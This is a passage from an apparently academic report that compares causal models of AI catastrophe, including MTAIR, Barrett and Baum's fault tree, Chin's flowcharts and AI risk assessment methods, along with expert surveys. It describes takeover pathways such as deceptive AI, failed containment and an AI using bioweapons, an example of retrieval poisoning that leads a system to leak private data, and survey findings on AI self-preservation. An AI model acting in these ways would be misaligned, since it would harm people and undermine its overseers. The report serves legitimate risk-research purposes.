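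The diagram shows deception as a cause of both continued misalignment and influence-seeking, which a chain of premises cannot show. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the system is deceptive. If it is, it will certainly stay misaligned and seek influence. If it isn't, each of these has an independent 20 percent chance. Each then has a 60 percent chance overall, and multiplying the two as if they were unrelated would give a 36 percent chance of both. The correct figure is 52 percent, the average of 100 percent if the system is deceptive and 4 percent if it isn't. Carlsmith's method could reach that figure by making the second probability conditional on the first, but his chain would not show that deception was the reason.

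### "Not a causal model per se"

The MTAIR team warns that its diagram is "not a causal model per se". The arrows show inferences, and some are also causal. The notation does not mark which ones, so a researcher who wants to code interviews has to separate the causal arrows from the rest.

The arrow from fast progress to failed course correction can be read as causal. If a law slowed progress after HLMI appeared, people would have more time to notice and fix a misbehaving system. If an interviewee said, "It's moving so fast that nobody will catch the mistakes," a coder would mark the link as present. If she added that governments should slow things down, the coder could record a remedy that follows from her account of the cause.

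An arrow from the analogies module works differently. Some researchers argue that human intelligence evolved quickly, and that improving AI may therefore be easy even around the human level. The model handles such clues with a naive Bayes classifier, a formula that updates a probability on several pieces of evidence while treating them as independent once the answer is known. For a single clue E,

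P(easy | E) = P(E | easy) P(easy) / [P(E | easy) P(easy) + P(E | hard) P(hard)].

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is easy to improve. She also thinks that rapid human evolution had a 60 percent chance of happening if AI is easy to improve and a 40 percent chance if it is hard. Learning that evolution was rapid should raise her estimate that AI is easy to improve to 60 percent. But the speed of human evolution doesn't affect how easy AI is to improve, so changing it would not slow AI down.

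An interviewee might still offer the same clue: "We went from apes to astronauts in no time, so why wouldn't computers shoot past us?" The coder should record her belief that AI could improve suddenly and, separately, evolution as her reason for it. If the evolution node stayed in the reference model, people who never mentioned evolution would appear to have missed a cause of catastrophe. Most interviewees would probably not mention it, and that omission would not show whether they understood the danger.

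MTAIR can still serve as a reference model despite the team's caveat that not all its arrows are causal. Decision analysts' influence diagrams also contain non-causal arrows, and researchers using the mental-models method have been able to work with them. But MTAIR devotes a whole module to evidence, so a researcher needs to remove the arrows that can't be read as causes.

Pruning would remove the nodes about human evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI, along with the comparisons with companies and states. The conclusions they support can stay as background conditions, like the amount of radon in the soil. If AI is easy to improve, it will tend to improve quickly regardless of what anyone believes about human evolution. Pruning would also remove the parts that go out of date soonest. The module's evidence from machine learning includes GPT-3, a language model from 2020,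 while the arrow from speed to course correction doesn't need that kind of updating.

If two conclusions rest on the same analogy, a person who changes her mind about the analogy should revise both. The pruned diagram would no longer show this connection, which matters for forecasting but much less for finding out what lay people think causes the harm.

The arrows into "catastrophe" are partly definitional, because the model counts a misaligned project with a decisive advantage as catastrophic. A coder should keep these arrows but not expect interviewees to explain them. The arrows from safety research look causal, but the team was still working out the mechanisms by which many of the research agendas were supposed to help. Someone would have to supply those mechanisms before a coder could judge what a lay person said about them.

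### The planned expert elicitation

Pruning can show which arrows make sense as causes but not whether experts accept them, so the team planned to ask experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a method that Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were adapting from anthropology and sociology. In a pile sort, participants group cards with AI safety terms in whatever way seems useful. They explain their choices, add cards for missing terms and duplicate any that belong in several groups. The team wanted to find out which terms experts understood in the same way before asking anyone for probabilities.

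At that point the team had tested the method only internally, and it had no good way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussions. It does not appear to have published any results from outside experts since. Sammy Martin, a contributor, has since described himself as "formerly of the MTAIR project". The team treated readers' comments on *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* as a form of elicitation, but people who comment on a technical forum are not a useful sample of experts.

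The comments show why the pile sort was a good idea. One reader objected to the node "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements", which referred to machine learning. People who expect today's methods to keep improving as they grow would agree with it, while people who believe those methods are a dead end and one great insight is still missing would disagree, yet both groups might expect a sudden takeoff. A team member replied that later parts of the model separated these views. Still, an expert who answered the question as worded could have ended up on the wrong side of the diagram.

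### Extracting diagrams with language models

Building MTAIR by hand was slow. In his master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed up the work with language models. His system, AMTAIR, first turns a text into an outline with causes indented beneath their effects. It then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. Meyer tested AMTAIR mainly on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it cut weeks of work to minutes.

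Speed would help in building a reference model, because a researcher could extract diagrams from a dozen experts' writings and see which arrows recur. But in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's second chapter, Meyer treats the arrows of a Bayesian network as causal, so that a user can ask what would happen if somebody intervened on a node. MTAIR's arrows and the steps between Carlsmith's premises are not causal in this sense. If the software turned an inferential step into an arrow, the user would get an answer about an intervention that the original argument never supported.

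The chapter also misreports details of Carlsmith's argument. It lists six premises, citing MTAIR's version of the argument, and assigns 95 percent to the claim that AI systems will pursue objectives in the world. Carlsmith's own report assigns that figure to the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The list also includes a probability of 50 percent, which he gave to none of his premises. Its six probabilities multiply to about 6.4 percent, but the chapter gives the result as roughly 5 percent. The list is background to the thesis, not output from the software, so these errors aren't evidence that the extraction failed. They do mean that researchers should check any extracted model against the original text.

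Validation is difficult because two careful readers can draw different diagrams from the same text. Meyer had two people independently extract the structure of a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. In his appendix on validation, he observes that experts tend to agree about central claims and differ over details. For many purposes, he would treat two diagrams as equivalent if they preserve the same causal paths, even if one has extra nodes. This standard is sensible, but the test was small, with two human readers and one paper, and Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

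Language models can also code interviews. Causal Map's *Summary validation* reports a test of software that finds causal links in what people say. Human raters checked whether each link had the right endpoints and direction, whether the speaker had made a causal claim, and whether the claim was about something real rather than hypothetical. With no list of categories, 84 percent of 180 links passed every check, and with a partial list, 87 percent of 172 did. These figures come from the developer and cover a single, fairly easy dataset. The last check would also be a problem in interviews about AI catastrophe, where nearly everything people say is hypothetical.

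### Newer mapping projects

More recent projects mostly map particular harms instead of the debate as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces pathways for six types of risk, including cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* divides risk into scenarios, then estimates how often each begins, how likely it is to continue to the end and how much harm it would do. This project did hold workshops with experts, who preferred narrow questions to broad ones, according to Jakub Krys, who works on it.

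That preference suits a node-by-node model, but it doesn't determine which nodes to include. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to compare scenario models with Bayesian networks. They found no consensus on the state of the art, and they note that people disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers. They cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as parts of the loss-of-control problem. This newer work is therefore most detailed where MTAIR has little detail, but it does not replace the whole map.

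### How MTAIR scores

| Requirement | As published | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main pathways | Mostly, but unevenly | Mostly, but unevenly |
| Arrows can bear a causal reading | Some | Mostly |
| Contains things people can act on | Partly | Partly |
| Rival experts can accept the structure | Untested | Untested |
| Coders can match statements to nodes | Poorly | Fairly well on the branch above |
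| Works without agreed probabilities | Yes | Yes |

MTAIR covers more than Carlsmith's premises do, since it also includes gradual loss of control and people who use AI destructively. However, most of its detail concerns technical questions, as do most of the interventions it suggests. A research funder could use the diagram to choose between safety agendas, but a voter's options fall mostly under "governing systems", a category that covers governments, institutions, laws and norms along with other AI systems. A researcher would have to split this category before asking the public about policies such as licensing or treaties.

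MTAIR is most useful to experts who disagree because it shows disputed claims as nodes. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will behave like an agent can answer no at that node and follow the consequences without rejecting the whole diagram. In a chain of premises, the same person has little left to do after the first premise she denies. But she might also object to the arrows between nodes, and because MTAIR's elicitation is unfinished, it is unknown how often experts would do so.

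The diagrams' jargon and size make interviews harder to code. Few interviewees will say anything that a coder can match to "mesa-optimisation", although they may well say that a machine could learn to want the wrong thing. The nodes need plain descriptions like that, and many of the smaller ones should be merged.

The lack of probabilities is the smallest difficulty, because a researcher can use the qualitative map to compare causal beliefs without them. The team published the map before it had any expert estimates, and acknowledged that the conceptual model might prove more valuable than the estimates.

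## Fault trees and pathway flowcharts as reference models

A fault tree needs less pruning than MTAIR because it leaves out evidence and shows only the events and conditions that combine to produce an outcome. Analysts build it backwards from the disaster, asking what would have to go wrong. A pathway flowchart runs forwards from a source of danger to the harm. Researchers have drawn AI catastrophe in both formats, and some newer risk models combine them.

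### How a fault tree works

The top event in a fault tree is the outcome the analyst wants to explain. Gates connect it to the events below. An AND gate requires all the events under it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. The basic events at the bottom are the ones the analyst doesn't break down further. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

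Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its customer records, and the top event is that the agent permanently deletes them. This invented tree has four basic events:

```
records lost
    |
   AND
    +-- A: agent issues the delete command
    +-- nothing stops it
            |
            OR
            +-- AND
            |    +-- B: automatic monitor misses it
            |    +-- C: human reviewer misses it
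            +-- D: someone has switched off the checks
```

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. This tree has two: {A, B, C} and {A, D}. If the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 10, 20, 30 and 5 percent, and the events are independent, then

P(nothing stops it) = 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.107,

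P(records lost) = 0.1 × 0.107 = 0.0107, or about 1.1 percent.

Cut sets can help researchers analyze lay beliefs even without numbers. If an interviewee says, "It's fine as long as a person checks it," a coder can record that a perfect reviewer would block the route {A, B, C} but not {A, D}. Preventing A would block both. The radon diagram can't support this kind of judgement because its arrows don't show whether a cause is sufficient on its own.

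The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the reviewer sees only the commands that the monitor flags, he will miss everything the monitor misses, and the chance of losing the records rises to 2.4 percent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, though the assumption is rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such connections soon becomes laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

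### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, joined a fault tree to an influence diagram. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces ever more intelligent successors, a process called takeoff, until one or more superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to cause a global catastrophe. The top event requires all six of these conditions:

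1. Superintelligence through takeoff is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Conditions 1 to 3 give the AI its advantage, and conditions 4 to 6 mean that it uses the advantage to do harm. Further gates divide some of the conditions. For example, a seed AI might have a novel design or be a copy of a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation.

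The branch under condition 4 is unusually easy to code. The goals can turn out unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because the developers implement it badly, because an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. An interviewee who knows nothing about AI research could still say "They'll get one line of code wrong," which is an implementation failure, or "Who decides what's good for us?", which at least touches on the theory.

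But some of the links, like some of MTAIR's, are definitional. A simulated brain is one kind of seed AI, so an interviewee who never mentions brain simulation has only left out an example.

The choice of gate can matter more than the choice of events. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but they then restate this as requiring both failures. If each safeguard has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, containment fails 75 percent of the time under the first wording and 25 percent under the second. Their definition of containment favours the second, because a superintelligence that people have boxed in has not gained a decisive advantage. A researcher would have to settle which gate is correct before telling an interviewee that one safeguard is enough.

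Elsewhere they deliberately leave the gate undecided and label it "AND/OR?". For example, they do not know whether developers would need both safety measures built in before takeoff and measures taken during it, or whether either would be enough. Training an AI during takeoff might work only if its designers had first made it open to training. With the gate undecided, experts who disagree about the logic can share a diagram, and coders should not mark either answer as a mistake.

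The influence diagram adds five interventions: boards that review risky research, encouragement of safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement built into the AI, and other AIs that keep it in check. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from each intervention to each event it might affect, because the same intervention may work better on some events than on others. For example, review boards might have more success with a large, dedicated project to imitate parts of the brain than with an AI that emerges from the internet. Encouragement of safety research alone has thirty arrows, and Barrett and Baum call their selection illustrative.

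Barrett and Baum took the structure of their fault tree from published work, particularly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. Several writers on the subject commented on a draft, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that catastrophe is likely without a dedicated effort to prevent it, and Mark Waser, who has suggested that AIs could make their own goals safe. The commenters came from more than one camp, but their comments don't show that they accepted the gates. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities.

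Because the tree covers only recursive self-improvement, "people create a seed AI" belongs to every cut set. The tree omits catastrophes in which human researchers keep improving AI by ordinary means, without any takeoff, until they lose control of it. It also omits those in which a terrorist uses an ordinary model to make a weapon. People with bad intentions appear only as adversaries who make the superintelligence's goals unsafe. Barrett and Baum include catch-all branches for other seed AIs and other failures, but no top-level branch for catastrophes without a takeoff.

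They also assume for this analysis that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe would need a different top event, and the AI's goals would then matter less.

### Six pathways from hazard to harm

The flowcharts in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, are much broader in scope. Chin chose six commonly discussed risks and described each as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence.

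| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model that can carry out cyberattacks | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
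| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

For each risk, Chin then draws a flowchart of one example. The biological one draws on a RAND report and a paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey. In words, it runs like this:

1. Developers build a biological design tool, an AI system that helps scientists design biological molecules.
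2. They deploy it.
3. A malicious actor uses it to help design a dangerous biological agent.
4. The actor produces the agent.
5. The actor releases it.
6. The agent spreads and causes mass injury and death.

Developers can intervene early by limiting what the tool can do. Governments can intervene late by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

A coder could easily match lay statements to the steps in this flowchart. "Some lunatic could use it to cook up a plague" covers steps 3 and 4. "Anyone with a chatbot could wipe out a city" skips the steps between the tool and the deaths, so the interviewer could ask what the person would have to do in between. Chin's historical comparison, the 2001 anthrax letters, shows why production matters. The letters killed five people in the United States, and investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew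 how to grow, harvest and dry the spores.

AI mainly makes existing steps in this pathway easier, which a fault tree represents badly. If a researcher put all six steps under one AND gate, removing the AI tool would appear to prevent the attack, even though a skilled group might manage without it. The kind of arrow that Barrett and Baum use for interventions would be more accurate. It would run from the tool to design, and perhaps to production, to show that the tool makes those steps more likely to succeed.

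The flowchart for sudden loss of control is harder to use as a standard because it follows *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Chin acknowledges that some people may find the details unrealistic. An interviewee who imagines an AI shutting down the power grid instead of building drones has not misunderstood the risk. The researcher should replace the drones and bioweapons with a broader node, such as "AI uses physical force or sabotage against people", and keep them as examples.

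The format also fits some risks better than others. Environmental harm builds up continuously, so no single event sets it off. In the geopolitical case, almost anything could be the trigger, and the hazard results from an earlier race to develop AI. A coder would learn more from the links between the race, international tension and war than from the incident that started the fighting.

Chin also characterises each risk on seven dimensions. The table compares two of the risks.

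| Dimension | What it records | CBRN weapons | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable, or competent |
| Entity | Whether humans, AIs or both are the source | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
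| Linearity | Whether the harm follows a direct chain or arises through cascades and feedback | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable, or first-order |

These dimensions could help coders classify stories that match none of the flowcharts. If an interviewee describes a dictator using AI surveillance to stay in power, the coder can at least record that humans deliberately used a capable system to cause harm. Chin suggests that this case has similar dimensions to CBRN weapons but a very different pathway.

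The values need testing first. Gradual loss of control has double entries because Chin's discussion of the risk and the paper's summary table disagree. The value for the reach of CBRN weapons is also puzzling, because Chin defines internalised harm as falling mainly on people directly involved in the chain of activity, and most victims of a pandemic would be bystanders. If one author's classifications vary like this, two interview coders may well disagree too.

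### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe an accident is by tracing the events that could lead to it. Nuclear engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which start from an event such as a loss of coolant and branch according to whether each safeguard works. The classical method assumes that analysts can list the main failures in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

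They therefore begin with a taxonomy instead of a list of known accidents. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, as well as the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. They then trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one worked example, a system that can take in outside documents stores a misleading one planted by an attacker. A later query retrieves the document, which prompts the system to send private data to someone unauthorised.

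Working in both directions should catch routes that one direction alone would miss. The taxonomy also makes assessors consider harms caused by an AI's incompetence, its skill, or a combination of the two. But it doesn't guarantee they will think of every pathway, and Wisakanto and colleagues say listing them all is impossible.

Assessors estimate likelihood in broad bands, mostly a factor of ten wide, and severity on a six-level scale. When members of a team disagree substantially, they compare their reasons in a procedure adapted from the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning. The team then adopts the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether a system is safe, but a poor standard for judging lay beliefs, because a lay person who agreed with the typical assessor would appear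 to underestimate the risk.

Experts from high-consequence industries reviewed the framework repeatedly. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, they particularly liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and traces causes in both directions, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. The experts' feedback was more about the procedure than about whether any given pathway is true. The workbook that implements the framework was still an alpha version in initial user testing.

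*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a firmer basis for its steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. The researchers first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, then estimated how much AI adds. One expert reviewed each baseline model, checking its values and suggesting corrections. The team ran a Delphi study with cybersecurity experts on only one scenario and experimented with language models as estimators to cover more.

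A single reviewer can catch a mistake but can't show that experts agree, and checking a model's values is different from checking which steps belong in it. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks at least twenty advisers and reviewers, including Seth Baum and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, but notes that their help does not imply endorsement. The field is small and the same people review much of the work, so these models are not entirely independent checks on one another.

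Jackson and colleagues point out that ATT&CK also has no equivalent for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. A researcher could borrow well-tested steps for a cyberattack but would have to build the misalignment part of the diagram from theory and expert judgement. The model would be most detailed where past attacks provide evidence, so an interviewee might seem to know less about cyberattacks simply because that part had more nodes to miss.

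### Comparing the formats

Flowcharts are easier to use in interviews because they set out a story in concrete steps. But each of Chin's flowcharts shows only one scenario, and Chin says other plausible scenarios are missing.

A fault tree can represent many scenarios at once, but it includes only the branches someone thought of, and readers tend not to notice missing ones. A box marked "other" makes the tree logically complete but doesn't help a coder decide what belongs there. The researcher can add a branch when interviews reveal a route the experts missed, as in Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's version of the method.

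The two formats can also be combined, with the upper part of a tree showing which conditions have to occur together and flowcharts illustrating the routes below. The scores that follow use Barrett and Baum's tree and Chin's flowcharts.

| Requirement | Fault tree | Flowcharts |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main pathways | No | Yes, but one example of each |
| Arrows can bear a causal reading | Mostly | Mostly |
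| Contains things people can act on | Yes | Yes |
| Rival experts can accept the structure | Untested, though open gates help | Untested |
| Coders can match statements to nodes | Well in some branches | Well |
| Works without agreed probabilities | Yes | Yes |

Most of the interventions in the tree are for AI developers and researchers. Voters could support review boards or public money for safety research, but few will have a view on whether one AI should police another. Chin's measures include pandemic preparedness, clean energy and help for people who lose their jobs to AI, which are closer to the choices governments already put to the public.

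Neither format needs probabilities, but an AND gate is still a strong assumption, because it implies that removing any one condition would prevent the outcome. An expert who thought a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage would reject Barrett and Baum's tree, whatever its probabilities. The same expert might accept an influence diagram in which that advantage only made catastrophe more likely.

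## Choosing whose expertise defines the model

A reference model records what particular experts believe. The choice of experts matters little for radon, because a geologist, a ventilation engineer and a lung specialist would each fill in a different part of much the same diagram. But different experts would draw different diagrams of AI catastrophe, so a lay remark that is mistaken according to one diagram could be reasonable according to another.

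### Six panels and what they can judge

At least six groups have a claim to be consulted. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from what each group studies.

| Panel | Nodes it can judge best | If it drew the diagram alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Capabilities, training, what tests can reveal | Much detail on how systems work, little on what happens after release |
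| AI safety researchers | Objectives, deception, correction | Misalignment in detail, misuse in one or two boxes |
| Security and biosecurity specialists | The steps of an attack, and defences against it | Misuse in detail, with AI only as a tool |
| Social scientists and AI ethics scholars | Competition, dependence, institutions, who bears the harm | Catastrophe as a late stage of harms that already exist |
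| Forecasters | Dates, probabilities, precise definitions of outcomes | Clear outcomes with few mechanisms |
| Risk analysts | Gates, shared causes, missing branches | Sound logic with borrowed content |

No single field's experts can judge a whole pathway. In Chin's example of a biological attack, machine-learning researchers can judge whether a design tool could suggest a more dangerous agent, but biosecurity specialists know what it takes to produce and release one. If only machine-learning researchers built the expert model, they might draw a single arrow from the tool to mass death, omitting production and release. An interviewee who omitted the same steps would then match the expert model.

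Researchers can also worry about a pathway without being able to draw it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Most of them thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. The sample is small, but it suggests that machine-learning researchers would at least remember to include misuse and structural pathways. They would still need other people to fill in the details of those pathways.

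The choice of panel also affects whether the public seems too worried or not worried enough. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios about AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. The public looks too worried compared with these experts, but might look complacent compared with a panel of safety researchers. The scenarios ranged from art and medicine to warfare, so the gap may be different for catastrophe alone.

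### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how much the makeup of a panel could matter. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The other people invited included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and people from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which supplied most of the safety researchers. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked in AI safety.

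Field found two clusters of beliefs. One, the "controllable tool" view, is that AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other, the "uncontrollable agent" view, is that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These are clusters of beliefs rather than two separate groups of people. Someone can think the warnings go too far and still want researchers to take the problem seriously. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100).

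The table gives average agreement with three of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

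Suppose an interviewee says, "You can always pull the plug." A model based on the safety researchers' views would classify this as a misconception. The academics' average is close to the midpoint, so a model based on their views would treat it as an open question. A panel with equal numbers of each would average 2.11 and lean towards calling it a mistake, but only because of the proportions chosen for the panel.

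The groups are much closer on self-preservation, so they seem to disagree less about whether an advanced system would try to stay switched on than about whether it would succeed. If so, they dispute the arrow from correction to power-seeking more than the reasons a system might resist correction. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7, for instance), which suggests the group had only about seven people.

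### Uninformed or self-selected?

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Twenty-one percent said they knew it well or fairly well, which the survey's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.

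People who knew the concepts tended to be more concerned. One of these concepts was scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a researcher should give more weight to people who know the arguments, just as she would ask a radon scientist about radon. Experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in how it might escape control.

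The other reading is that people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to learn its vocabulary, so the familiar group would be concerned because of who joined it. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The ERA fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. Carlsmith has said that he mostly talks to people who share his concern, so asking his colleagues to check his diagram would not help much.

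More recent interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, have the same problem. In 2026 it published conversations with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

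Field's results don't show which reading is right, but they do limit how much unfamiliarity can explain. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People can also have the idea without knowing the term. Fifty-one percent expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

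Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

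A researcher can reduce both problems by giving every panellist the same short explanation of a node before asking about it, and by recording how concerned each already was. The most concerned respondents, however, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, which is a reason to ask other people about training and testing.

### What a forecasting record can settle

Another way to choose between experts is to see who predicts better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried this in 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It offered prizes for accurate forecasts and gave participants reasons to persuade one another. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the hope was for the two groups to converge, but they did not. According to *Announcing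 "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The experts had thought it 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

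Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. More importantly for a reference model, accuracy on these questions was not detectably related to a person's views on long-term risk.

The results are a modest reason to let domain experts define the nodes about AI capabilities. They don't show whose account of catastrophe is right, because someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether people could correct a dangerous system. Excluding forecasters would also remove many sceptics, since nine of the eleven sceptics in a later study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, were superforecasters.

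In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but the arrows in a causal diagram have no median. If half a panel thinks that warning shots lead to better correction and half thinks they don't, a faint arrow between the two nodes represents neither opinion, so the researcher has to record the disagreement.

### The large surveys of 2026

A larger sample would fix the problem of having only seven safety researchers, and several recent surveys are much larger than Field's. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. The details here come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent put the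 chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the previous survey.

The selection rule is clear, but the survey probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues. Their staff know the most about how the newest systems behave in testing. The survey also dates from December 2024, so its respondents answered before the incidents of 2026.

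The wording of the survey's questions greatly affected the answers. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Panel members could therefore appear to disagree about a node by 56 years only because they had answered different questions.

The wording of the extinction question is also disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed the question in its previous survey, and reports the complaint that attention to speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. People who make that complaint might decline to join a panel about catastrophe, and the remaining experts would then appear to agree more than the field as a whole does.

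For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited more widely. Their 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel came from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further steps to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That dollar threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The percentages therefore can't be compared with AI Impacts' figure for extinction or disempowerment.

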